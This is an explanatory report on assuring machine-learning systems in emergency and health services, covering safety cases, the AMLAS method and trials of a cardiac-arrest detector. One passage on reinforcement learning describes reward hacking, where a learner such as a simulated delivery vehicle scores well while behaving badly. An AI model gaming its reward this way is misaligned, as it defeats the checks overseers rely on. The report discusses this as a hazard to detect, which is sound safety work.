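# Assuring machine-learning systems in safety-critical public services: methods, disciplines and research consortia

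## What does it mean to assure a machine-learning system in a public service?

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed most of its methods for aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors and other machines whose failure can kill people. Hospitals, police call lines and ambulance services now buy software that learns its behaviour from data, and somebody has to decide whether that software is safe enough. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported for a US emergency-services news site that 42 per cent of the country's 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. That figure combines centres that are only looking at products with centres that run them on live calls, so it is better evidence of interest than of use.

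An ambulance control room is a good running example. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Ramos describes the basic job of a dispatch centre, which he thinks has changed little since the 1980s. A person answers the call, types what the caller reports into a computer, decides how urgent it is and sends someone. Ambulance call-takers also coach callers, for instance through chest compressions, until the crew arrives. In this example, software also analyses the conversation as it happens and alerts the call-taker on screen when it classifies the call as a probable cardiac arrest, meaning that the patient's heart has stopped pumping.

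### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A system or service is safety-critical if its failure can cause death or serious injury. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists emergency call systems alongside flight controls, ventilators and automatic train protection.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In an emergency control room, one hazard is a cardiac arrest that nobody recognises while the caller is on the line. A software fault can cause this, but so can a bad phone line or a call-taker who reads the alert and doesn't believe it. "The software crashed" describes a cause, and a list of such causes can leave out the patient altogether. White, in a thesis on health IT in the NHS, found that people who manage clinical risk often misunderstand the word "hazard", and that the hazards they write down rarely capture what could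 happen to the patient.

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies committee, which adapted its vocabulary from an international guide for standards writers, adds the idea of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. A system counts as safe when its risk is below that level, so a safe system still carries some risk, and the same software can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. Engineers have made commercial jets safe enough that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Choosing the tolerable level for a control room is harder, partly because call-takers already miss some cardiac arrests without any software. The committee thinks engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle such levels through discussion.

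Assurance is usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". For the cardiac-arrest alert, the top claim might be that the control room, with the alert switched on, is acceptably safe for emergency calls in English and Welsh from one region. Those circumstances are the system's operating conditions. The top claim depends on smaller claims that the model flags a stated share of real arrests, call-takers act on the flags, false alerts don't pull ambulances away from other patients, and calls carry on normally if the software stops. Evidence that call-takers act on the flags has to come from call-takers at work, because testing the model on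 recordings doesn't show how they respond.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) cites an observation by the Health Foundation, a British charity, that a written case exposes assumptions people had made without noticing, so that others can challenge them.

### Why learned software is harder to assure

Older safety-critical software does a tightly defined job. Habli and colleagues give infusion pumps and pacemakers as examples. Developers can specify in advance what the software must do, and testers can check it against that specification.

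Nobody can write a full specification for recognising a cardiac arrest over the phone, because callers describe it in such different ways. One says that her husband has fainted, another that he is snoring strangely, and a third only screams an address. Developers instead collect recorded calls, label each one as an arrest or not, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The National Academies committee therefore describes the specification of a learned component as "a set of training examples". If the recordings include nobody who speaks through an interpreter, the specification doesn't cover those callers, and nothing in it shows that they are missing.

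Habli and colleagues work through a hospital example. AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London built to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, works from 48 items in the electronic patient record. Some fluid loss never gets into that record, because no device measures it. The software could therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom any doctor at the bedside can see is already waterlogged. (At the time of the paper the researchers had tried the system only on past data, so this is an error that the paper foresees, and nobody had observed it.)

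The errors of learned software are also statistical. Training reduces a "loss", a measure of the model's errors across the training examples, but the loss rarely reaches zero. A rare kind of call adds little to the total, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on the calls that a safety engineer worries about. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard test with an error rate of one in a billion, which it takes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is about thirty million times higher, and the committee does not think existing machine-learning methods alone can close the gap.

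The comparison is a little unfair to a control room, because one number counts wrong labels on pictures and the other counts failures of a critical subsystem in service. Not every subsystem has to meet the strictest target, either. The committee's example puts traffic lights at the bottom of a four-step scale of required integrity and fly-by-wire flight controls at the top. Where an advisory alert belongs on that scale depends on how much call-takers come to rely on it. Engineers still have to make the whole system more dependable than its learned part, with other checks that work when the model is wrong. In a control room, the obvious check is the call-taker's ordinary script of questions, provided that people keep asking them.

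Assurance also depends on how well the training data match the place where the system is used. A learned model deserves trust only on inputs like those in its training data, and the National Academies committee explains why it is hard to define which inputs qualify. Developers often use data collected for another purpose, so no one has defined the data's boundary. Existing methods are poor at telling whether a new input falls inside that boundary. Engineers also cannot inspect a large model for gaps, because they can seldom work out what its millions of parameters represent. Corti, the Danish company whose cardiac-arrest detector went through a trial in Copenhagen, evidently recognized the importance of local data. Its 2019 agreement with Seattle's fire department described access to the city's own 911 calls as "critical", according to the newspaper reporter Beekman (2026), in *Report finds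 Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*.

Even a good match between recordings and live calls weakens over time. Habli and colleagues point out that a learned system changes the setting it enters, which can undo the assumptions in its safety case, so they propose revising the safety case for as long as the system is in use. For example, call-takers who have worked with an alert for a year may ask fewer questions of their own, and then the calls no longer resemble the recordings.

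McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety principles, such as searching for any single fault that could bring down the whole system, still apply but that engineers need to add to them. Their group at the University of York has published AMLAS, a six-stage method for the part of the safety case that covers the machine-learning component (the trained model, not the software, people and procedures around it).

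### Three claims that people confuse

"The model is accurate", "the system is safe" and "the service is better with it" are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A model's accuracy is measured on a particular set of test data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which developers hold back some data from training, run the finished model on it and count the errors. The paper treats the model's integration into a working system as a separate stage with its own evidence. Even as a description of test results, "accurate" can be misleading. Suppose an emergency control room receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are for cardiac arrests. A detector correctly flags 900 of these and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other calls. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its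 specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 98 per cent. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true cases, is only 31 per cent. Overall, it classifies 97.9 per cent of calls correctly, which is less than the 99 per cent that a program would score by never flagging anything.

Safety depends on the whole system in which a model is used. Habli and colleagues argue that once a clinician acts on a model's advice, the system to be assured includes the clinician. They complain that technologists often assess robustness, meaning how well the model's performance holds up, without tracing how a drop in performance could harm a patient. An accurate model can be part of an unsafe system if its alerts come too late to act on or if staff have learned to dismiss them. A mediocre model can still be used safely if something catches its mistakes. The UK Home Office's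 *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes a design of this kind for the police non-emergency line, where roughly four million of the twenty million calls a year are for other bodies. A model matches the caller's reason for ringing to a list and redirects calls that aren't for the police. The caller hears how the system has classified the call and can reject the classification, and any doubtful call goes straight to the police. The Home Office also reports testing for accents and phrasing. These claims come from the ministry's own press release, but they cover the system as well as the model.

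Judging whether software has improved an emergency service requires comparing what happens to the people who call with what would happen in the same service without the software. In i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*, an executive of United Hatzalah, an Israeli volunteer ambulance organisation, says its forecasts of where the next emergency will occur are approximately 90 per cent accurate and that the system "saves lives". The system may save lives, but showing this would require a comparison of patients' outcomes, which the accuracy figure does not provide. Accuracy also depends on the size of the area, since a forecast is easier to get right for a large district than for a single street.

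Since December 2023, Beekman reports, Corti's software has analysed all of Seattle's medical 911 calls and prompted dispatchers to send some of them to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The department's medical director credited the technology with a 50 per cent rise in calls to the nurse line, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32 per cent. Neither figure shows whether those callers did better or worse, and the department told Beekman that it had no outcome figures to share. The medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would come to use the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not.

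Safety and benefit can also conflict. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for a doctor using an advisory system. If she forms her own opinion first, the software adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, nobody is really checking it. This dilemma is probably less severe in a control room, where checking an alert may take one more question about the patient's breathing, but a call-taker with a queue of calls still has few seconds to spare for false alarms.

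### What is particular to public services

Callers in Seattle could not choose another emergency service, the way passengers can choose another airline, and the fire department had not told them about the software. "When you're calling 911, you're doing it because you have to," the law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman. This affects how much risk is tolerable, because the service cannot justify a risk by saying that users accepted it. The system must also work in a wider range of conditions, because an ambulance service has to answer whoever calls, in whatever state and language, while a company can restrict its product to the customers for whom it works well.

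A system's deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, is often not its developer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* warns that health IT may have design flaws, may fail, or may do harm because staff use it incorrectly. Neither the buyer nor the vendor has enough evidence for a whole safety case, because the buyer can see little of the design and the vendor can see little of the daily use. England has mandatory clinical-safety standards for health IT, including one for the organisation that deploys it. In Seattle, fire officials could not describe their current contracts with Corti to Beekman or explain how they measured its success, though the city was paying about $260,000 a year.

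The public may also ask for reasons. Calo holds that a person whom the service wrongly routes away from emergency care has a right to know how it happened. Habli and colleagues think it reasonable for a patient to want to know why a clinician followed a machine's recommendation. If the model is opaque, it may be impossible to reconstruct how it reached the recommendation, and the service must then justify its decision to rely on the model at all. In 2022 a retiree, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, never received care and died; her estate is suing. Her case predates the live prompts and so is not evidence about the software, but it is a reason to want records of how each transfer came about and of the waits that follow. The city was not tracking those waits. By September, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD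 over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026), officials were considering whether to start.

Seattle defends its system on the grounds that the dispatcher always decides. Medicine has long accepted advisory software on those terms, but the National Academies committee considers them inconsistent with much safety-critical practice, in which developers demonstrate safety before deployment and do not rely on a person to catch errors. The committee wants machine learning held to the same standard. Its advice applies only loosely to a control-room alert, because it concentrated on physical machines such as vehicles and robots. Waiting also does harm if the alert would have caught arrests that call-takers miss. Still, whether a human decides depends on how people behave when they use the software, which a service can check.

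### Four kinds of expertise

The National Academies committee found minimal interaction between safety engineers and the people who build machine-learning models. A control room needs both groups and two others.

Machine-learning engineers build and test the model. They can tell whether it performs well enough on real calls to this service that were not used to train it.

Human factors specialists study how people, tasks, tools and organisations work together, and use that knowledge in design. They ask what a call-taker will do when the alert appears while she is talking to someone who is panicking, and what she will do after the fifth false alert that week.

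Systems engineers specify, design and check the whole system and the connections between its parts. They ask which combinations of events could leave a dying patient without help, including combinations in which every part works as its maker intended.

IT staff connect the software to the telephone lines and the dispatch computer and keep it running. They work with information governance specialists, who decide who may use which data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. Together they must establish whether this organisation can lawfully get the calls to the model and the alert back to the screen, at every hour of the day, with its existing equipment.

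## How is a safety argument for a machine-learning component built?

Engineers build the argument while they build the model, so that every decision about requirements, data and training leaves a record they can later cite as evidence. AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York, sets out how to do this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is a handbook for the method, with numbered activities and templates. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reworks the last stage and applies all six to software that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. Both versions require others to have already analysed the whole service and derived its safety requirements. AMLAS then deals with the requirements that fall on the machine-learning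 component.

### Drawing the argument

In a long safety case written as prose, it is hard to see which evidence supports which claim. Engineers in many industries therefore draw the argument as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds a strategy (the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones), and a circle holds a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Side boxes give the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for particular choices. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. The tree is complete when every branch ends in evidence, and a small diamond marks any branch that still needs work.

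AMLAS has a ready-made tree for each stage, with blanks for the details of the system. For the cardiac-arrest alert, with invented figures, a short argument might look like this in words:

- Claim: the detector meets the safety requirements that fall on it, for emergency calls in English and Welsh from one region.
  - Context: written descriptions of the control room, its callers and the detector's job.
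  - Assumption: the safety analysis of the control room arrived at the right requirements.
  - Strategy: argue first about the development of the model, then about its installation.
    - Claim: the model flags at least 90 per cent of cardiac arrests within the first minute of the call.
      - Justification: why 90 per cent is enough, given what call-takers catch without help.
      - Claim: the test calls represent the region's callers, and the developers never had access to them.
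        - Evidence: the test team's record of how it chose and guarded the calls.
      - Claim: the model reaches 90 per cent on those calls.
        - Evidence: the test results.
    - Claim: the model performs as well on the control room's equipment as it did in the laboratory.
      - Evidence: results of the same tests, rerun on that equipment.

A reviewer can dispute any line of this argument. She might accept the test results but reject the claim that the test calls represent the region, because hardly any are in Welsh. The assumption near the top needs particular care because AMLAS doesn't examine it, and Hawkins and colleagues leave it to the safety case for the whole system. If the people who analysed the control room overlooked a hazard, the detector could be dangerous even if every box in this tree were right.

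### The six stages

| Stage | What goes in | What engineers do | Evidence that comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which requirements fall on the component | A list of the component's requirements | The component meets its requirements in the stated surroundings |
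| Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Turn them into targets that developers can measure on a model, and check the translation | The targets; results of the check | The targets express what the requirements meant |
| Data management | The targets | Specify, gather and check the data | Data requirements and reasons for them; three data sets; a log; results of the checks | The data are good enough to develop and test the model |
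| Model learning | The targets; data for training and internal tests | Train many candidate models and choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The way the developers built the model was sound |
| Verification | The model; the targets; data the developers have not seen | Test the model independently, and sometimes prove properties mathematically | Verification results; reasons for the choice of tests | The model meets each target on new inputs |
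| Deployment (2025 version) | The model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the equipment | Record assumptions, check the equipment, test the installed model | A log of assumptions; a report on the equipment; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements once installed |

Engineers may repeat these stages several times. If verification shows that a model fails in some conditions, they may have to collect more data or rethink the targets.

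Scoping starts with the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many it will pass. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the car has several chances to detect it, but it must do so early enough to brake comfortably. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These requirements don't mention machine learning, so they would apply to any technology that did the job. The wording of the first requirement matters, because if the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, a detector that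 misses one sign in twenty in every frame could pass.

Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to consider human oversight when deciding how much to demand of the model. That includes the known weaknesses of oversight, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests). For cancer screening, engineers would record how closely an independent clinician checks the software's output. In the control room, a call-taker who asks about breathing regardless of what the screen shows would justify a looser requirement on the model than one who waits for the alert.

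The safety-requirements stage turns these demands into numbers that developers can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues require targets for performance and for robustness, so that the model keeps working when conditions vary. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into a single measure called mean average precision. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. They require the model to reach 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

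This looks like the weakest step in the example. A detector that found 90 per cent of the signs and never raised a false alarm would score about 0.90, although the scoping stage required 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold rarely captures safety, and they accept the target only if it is shown to satisfy all three original requirements. AMLAS has a separate activity for that check, in which experts review the targets or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the results. An average also hides the fact that some errors are more harmful than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less damage than reading it as 70. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise measures for safety as an open question.

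### Data, training and verification

Because the training examples serve as a specification, developers write requirements for the data too. AMLAS groups these under four properties: relevance (whether the data resemble what the system will encounter in use), completeness (whether they cover the range of conditions), accuracy (whether the measurements and labels are correct) and balance (whether there are enough examples of each kind). Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6 per cent of its training data, though doctors would use it for both sexes. To illustrate accuracy, they cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists had settled their disagreements over the labels than when a majority vote had decided them.

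In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so developers have to remove signs that British roads don't have. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed-limit signs and add synthetic images of heavy rain. They log each repair and the reason for it, because a repair can change what the model can do. For example, a model trained on the merged class can't tell one wildlife warning from another, which is harmless if the system only has to decide whether to stop.

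The number of combinations a complete dataset must cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues combine 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction to get 16,856 combinations. Developers of most practical systems can't collect data for every combination, so they have to find the gaps and explain why they don't matter. For emergency calls, the combinations multiply in the same way across language, background noise, line quality and the caller's relation to the patient.

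The data form three sets. Developers train models on the development data and try out promising ones on the internal test data. Other people gather the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep them from the developers. Developers who saw the verification data could train a model to get those particular examples right without fixing the wider fault.

In the model-learning stage, developers train many candidate models and pick one, which means deciding which errors matter most. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that sorts eye patients by urgency. It classed 13 urgent cases as routine, compared with 20 for one of the specialists who judged the same cases. Developers can shift the balance between missed cases and false alarms by moving the threshold at which the model raises a flag. In a control room, that threshold would determine how many false alerts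 call-takers receive for each extra arrest flagged. This stage produces two kinds of evidence, internal test results and a log of decisions and the reasons for them. A reviewer can use the log to check that the developers had reasons, but needs tests to judge whether those reasons were good.

An independent team then verifies the chosen model. Hawkins and colleagues say the degree of independence should match what is at stake, ranging from data collected at a different hospital to testers from a different organisation. The tests favour hard but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Paterson and colleagues sketch a test for fog alone, in which engineers thicken the fog step by step until the model's score drops below 0.90. The robustness claim holds if this happens only in fog thicker than the car is expected to encounter.

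Engineers can sometimes also prove that no disturbance below a given size will change the model's answer on a particular image. Such a proof covers only the images checked, and the techniques don't yet work on many of the large networks used in industry. Hawkins and colleagues add that a guarantee about tiny changes in pixel values is little help in predicting how the model will perform in rain. For a model that processes calls from distressed people, tests will probably have to provide nearly all the evidence.

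### Deployment, before and after the 2025 revision

The first five stages hardly changed between the two versions. In the 2021 version of the deployment stage, engineers connect the model to the rest of the system and write an "erroneous behaviour log" of the mistakes they expect from the model and the faulty inputs it may receive. They then show that the system stays acceptably safe when these occur. For example, a driving system can ignore a pedestrian's disappearance from the model's output for a few frames, because real pedestrians don't suddenly vanish. Engineers also test the whole system in operational scenarios, such as a patient's route through an eye clinic. They may run it alongside the existing system without using its output, or try it for six months in a hospital where clinicians can overrule it.

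The 2025 version replaces that log with a log of deployment assumptions, which covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the kinds of input the model is expected to receive. Engineers check the real equipment against the log and rerun the verification tests on that equipment. In the stop-sign car, for example, the on-board computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the laboratory results may no longer hold.

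The new version also includes a claim that somebody will notice and manage violated assumptions for as long as the system runs. (The 2021 guidance has a claim about behaviour in operation too, but leaves the argument for it to other documents.) Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which compares the model's performance with its targets during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still appropriate. Their example of offline monitoring is a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Clinical use revealed that the software could classify a sample correctly yet mark too little of the tissue on its map, a hazard nobody had identified during design. This discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

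In the revision, Paterson and colleagues treat system-level testing as outside AMLAS and refer engineers to companion guidance for it. The deployment stage therefore no longer includes the operational scenarios among its inputs or the list of expected mistakes among its outputs. A developer who followed only the 2025 stages could show that a cardiac-arrest detector works as well on the control room's computers as in the laboratory, without ever having a call-taker use it. Paterson and colleagues would object to that, since they say that AMLAS has to be combined with standards for the wider system.

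### The AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied part of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis software that advises on fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The team included some who had built the software and some who had written AMLAS. The AI Clinician was trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers gave the training algorithm past intensive-care records and a reward that was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The algorithm then looked for the doses that would lead to the highest reward, without labels marking each dose as right or wrong.

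According to Paterson and colleagues, scoping and safety requirements were the hard part because treatment in intensive care is so uncertain. Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and the team had no good simulator for finding safety limits without risk to patients. It therefore worked with expert clinicians and the medical literature to describe four plainly dangerous decisions, covering too little and too much of each drug. It then used a public database of hospital records to count how often clinicians had made those decisions and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended them at the same points.

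| Hazardous decision | Points at which the patient was at risk | How often clinicians made it | AI Clinician compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure; no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) | Less often |
| High blood pressure; maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) | Less often |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid; no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) | No significant difference |
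| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid; maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) | Less often |

The results for the AI Clinician held over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, which is important because doctors have no agreed cut-off for "low" or "high". But the statistical test treats each decision as independent, and many of them concern the same patient at different times, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the differences.

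Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points, a size they found by trial and error, for any decision that matched one of the four scenarios. Over 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model would have made 20,079, and the retrained model 18,929. The retrained model made about 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, but this reduced the rate only from 2.2 to 1.9 per cent of all decisions. The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper. Such a round gap looks more like an error than the result of some decisions fitting two scenarios. If the larger total is right, the model's advantage is somewhat bigger. The retrained model also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that clinicians had left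 untreated.

Even after being penalised for four specific mistakes, the model recommended them almost 19,000 times. The improvement is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the developers trained the model to avoid these scenarios and then scored it on the same ones. Festor and colleagues report the totals as shares of the training data, whereas AMLAS verification requires data that the developers have never seen. Festor and colleagues left data management and deployment out of this project, and describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient on its own.

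Past records also limited the study, because they contain only what happened after the treatment the doctor gave, not what would have happened after the treatment the software would have recommended. Statistical methods for estimating this are unreliable enough that Festor and colleagues did not try to link safe and unsafe decisions to patients' outcomes. They did estimate the overall value of each way of treating patients, in units of the model's reward. The original model scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. Penalties lower the score whatever happens to patients, so the drop from 99.5 to 90 can't settle whether the extra safety would make patients' outcomes worse.

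The records also omit clinicians' reasons. Clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure nearly untreated in over half of the cases, so either intensive care is alarmingly bad or the label "unsafe" covers many sensible decisions. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill by other measures, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped treatment, although the team had tried to exclude them. Other patients, with a particular kind of brain haemorrhage, may need unusually high blood pressure. Such cases inflate the clinicians' error rate and mislead the model in training, which makes the comparison with human doctors hard to interpret.

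The choice of hazards also depended on the records, since the team could define scenarios only from measurements in the database. The team lists other hazards that a finished system would need to cover, such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, analysed another hazard in sepsis software, a sudden jump in the vasopressor dose, which none of the four scenarios covers. How doctors would respond to the recommendations would have to be studied at the bedside.

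### Adapting the method to reinforcement learning

AMLAS assumes that developers have labelled examples, which are usually unavailable in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner learns by acting, mostly in a simulator, so the data it sees depend on what it does. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), also from York, presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the method for such systems.

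The biggest change is in data management, where three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan specifies the simulator, how each practice run begins and ends, and what the developers will track. The internal test plan describes how they will evaluate the result. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The four data properties apply to the practice environment. The simulator should behave like the real world (accuracy), cover the conditions of use (completeness) and produce inputs like those the finished system will receive (relevance). The learner should explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice (balance).

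Safety requirements need less translation than before. A detector's answer on one video frame is right or wrong, but a single turn of a wheel usually has to be judged together with the moves around it. If the software controls the whole vehicle, its targets are the vehicle's own safety requirements. Developers also have to log the reward function, the formula that scores the learner's behaviour, because a learner can find ways to score well while behaving badly, which is known as reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage the goods. Verification therefore has to measure the danger itself and can't rely on the reward. The deployment stage keeps the 2021 log of erroneous behaviour and extends it to sequences of actions.

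Imrie and colleagues tried the stages on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination before its energy ran out on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones and hit an obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions. In the developers' 1,000 test runs it arrived 60.2 per cent of the time, spent 15.9 steps in danger zones on average and hit an obstacle in 7.6 per cent of runs, so they passed it to the verification team. That team ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. Arrivals fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in danger zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed in that situation and recommended revising the three plans.

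Separate verification worked here, but the example's conclusions are stronger than its results justify. With 1,000 runs, chance alone can move the success rate by about three points either way, so 60.2 per cent doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60, and 57.6 per cent in 250 runs doesn't establish that it is below. The requirement on danger zones limits each mission, but an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many missions that went over 20. A reviewer reading this argument as a GSN tree would see that a claim about every mission rests on evidence about the average.

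The example's simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. Hospitals have no such simulator, and the AI Clinician had to learn from old records of other people's decisions. Software like that seems to need both the original method's data requirements, for the records, and AMLAS-RL's treatment of rewards and sequences.

### What two health-care companies made of AMLAS

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the working practice of two companies, in three one-hour workshops with each. One company makes software that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The other predicts which patients are at greatest risk of needing unplanned care and coaches them. Company staff and one of AMLAS's creators co-wrote the paper, so it is closer to a consultation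 than to an independent test.

Both companies accepted starting from the whole system and thought they could supply what the scoping stage needs. They already held data back for testing. They also agreed that verification data should be hidden from developers, although the company that predicts unplanned care called this tricky because extra data are hard to get.

Both companies set targets for measures such as sensitivity and assumed safety would follow, rather than deriving the targets from the safety requirements of the wider system. The mammogram company said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", though it conceded that overall safety takes more than that. The first two AMLAS stages would connect a model's targets to the system's safety requirements, which is probably the best reason for a health-care company to use the method. The other company warned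 that machine-learning engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their real job. There was also a general feeling that software should fill in most of the logs.

Laher and colleagues also wanted the 2021 guidance to add stages for monitoring and modifying a model after launch, and to name the points at which clinicians must take part, since their time is scarce. They noted that the guidance puts most of the responsibility for safe deployment on the developer, although the hospital also has to fit the software into its equipment and clinical routine. The workshops also produced a proposal for an explicit test of whether the model treats groups of patients fairly. Hawkins and colleagues mention ethnicity and gender only in notes and examples, which are not binding. Nobody could decide which of the four data properties covers drift, the gradual change in incoming data after training.

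Some of this has since changed. The 2025 version addresses drift in the deployment assumptions and makes monitoring part of the argument, and the NHS in England has published supplementary guidance on AMLAS for health care. The deployment stage still includes no activity for the deployer. An ambulance service that buys a detector will have to agree with the vendor on who checks the assumptions once the detector is in use on live calls, and who acts when one fails.

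## Why can an accurate model fail to help the people who use it?

A model that advises people can help only if its advice improves what they do. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested this in a randomised trial of Corti's cardiac-arrest detector. Dispatchers there take the calls as well as sending the ambulances, and the detector flagged more arrests than they recognised. But when they saw its alerts, they recognised only slightly more arrests than without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

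### The study on recordings

Dispatchers fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call. A caller who doesn't know that the patient's heart has stopped is unlikely to start chest compressions. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019), Blomberg, Folke and colleagues tested whether Corti's software could do better on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. The software transcribes a call and uses the text to classify it as an arrest or not. The Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed 918 of the calls as arrests. Corti ran the software, and researchers outside the company analysed the results.

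The model flagged 772 of the 918 arrests, and the dispatchers recognised 665. The model caught 117 that the dispatchers missed, the dispatchers caught 10 that the model missed, and both missed 136. The model was also quicker, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

Blomberg and colleagues noted that almost four out of five alerts would be false. They did not consider this a critical failure, because an alert would only prompt the dispatcher to pay more attention to whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They also noted that the model had classified each call at the end of the recording, when a live alert would be less useful, and they called for a randomised trial.

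### How the trial worked

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The detector analysed calls as they happened and updated its estimate every second. When the estimated probability of an arrest passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to an alert group or a control group. In the alert group, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the control group the system recorded the time of the alert but showed nothing. The comparison excluded calls that the detector did not flag.

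Dispatchers could ignore a warning. If they heeded it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

Blomberg and colleagues call the trial double-masked. The people who reviewed the recordings didn't know which group a call belonged to, and when dispatchers saw no alert, they couldn't tell whether one had been suppressed or the model hadn't raised one. But dispatchers who saw an alert knew it, as they would in any trial of visible alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they could form an opinion of the alerts and carry it from one call to the next.

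The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 of them (74.7 per cent) because the server was too small and had periods of downtime. The outages were spread evenly across the day and across dispatchers, so they did not bias the comparison, and the team extended the trial to make up for the missed calls. But losing the detector on one call in four would be a hazard for a service that relied on it. Dispatchers could not tell when the model was down, because a screen without a warning looked the same whether or not it was running.

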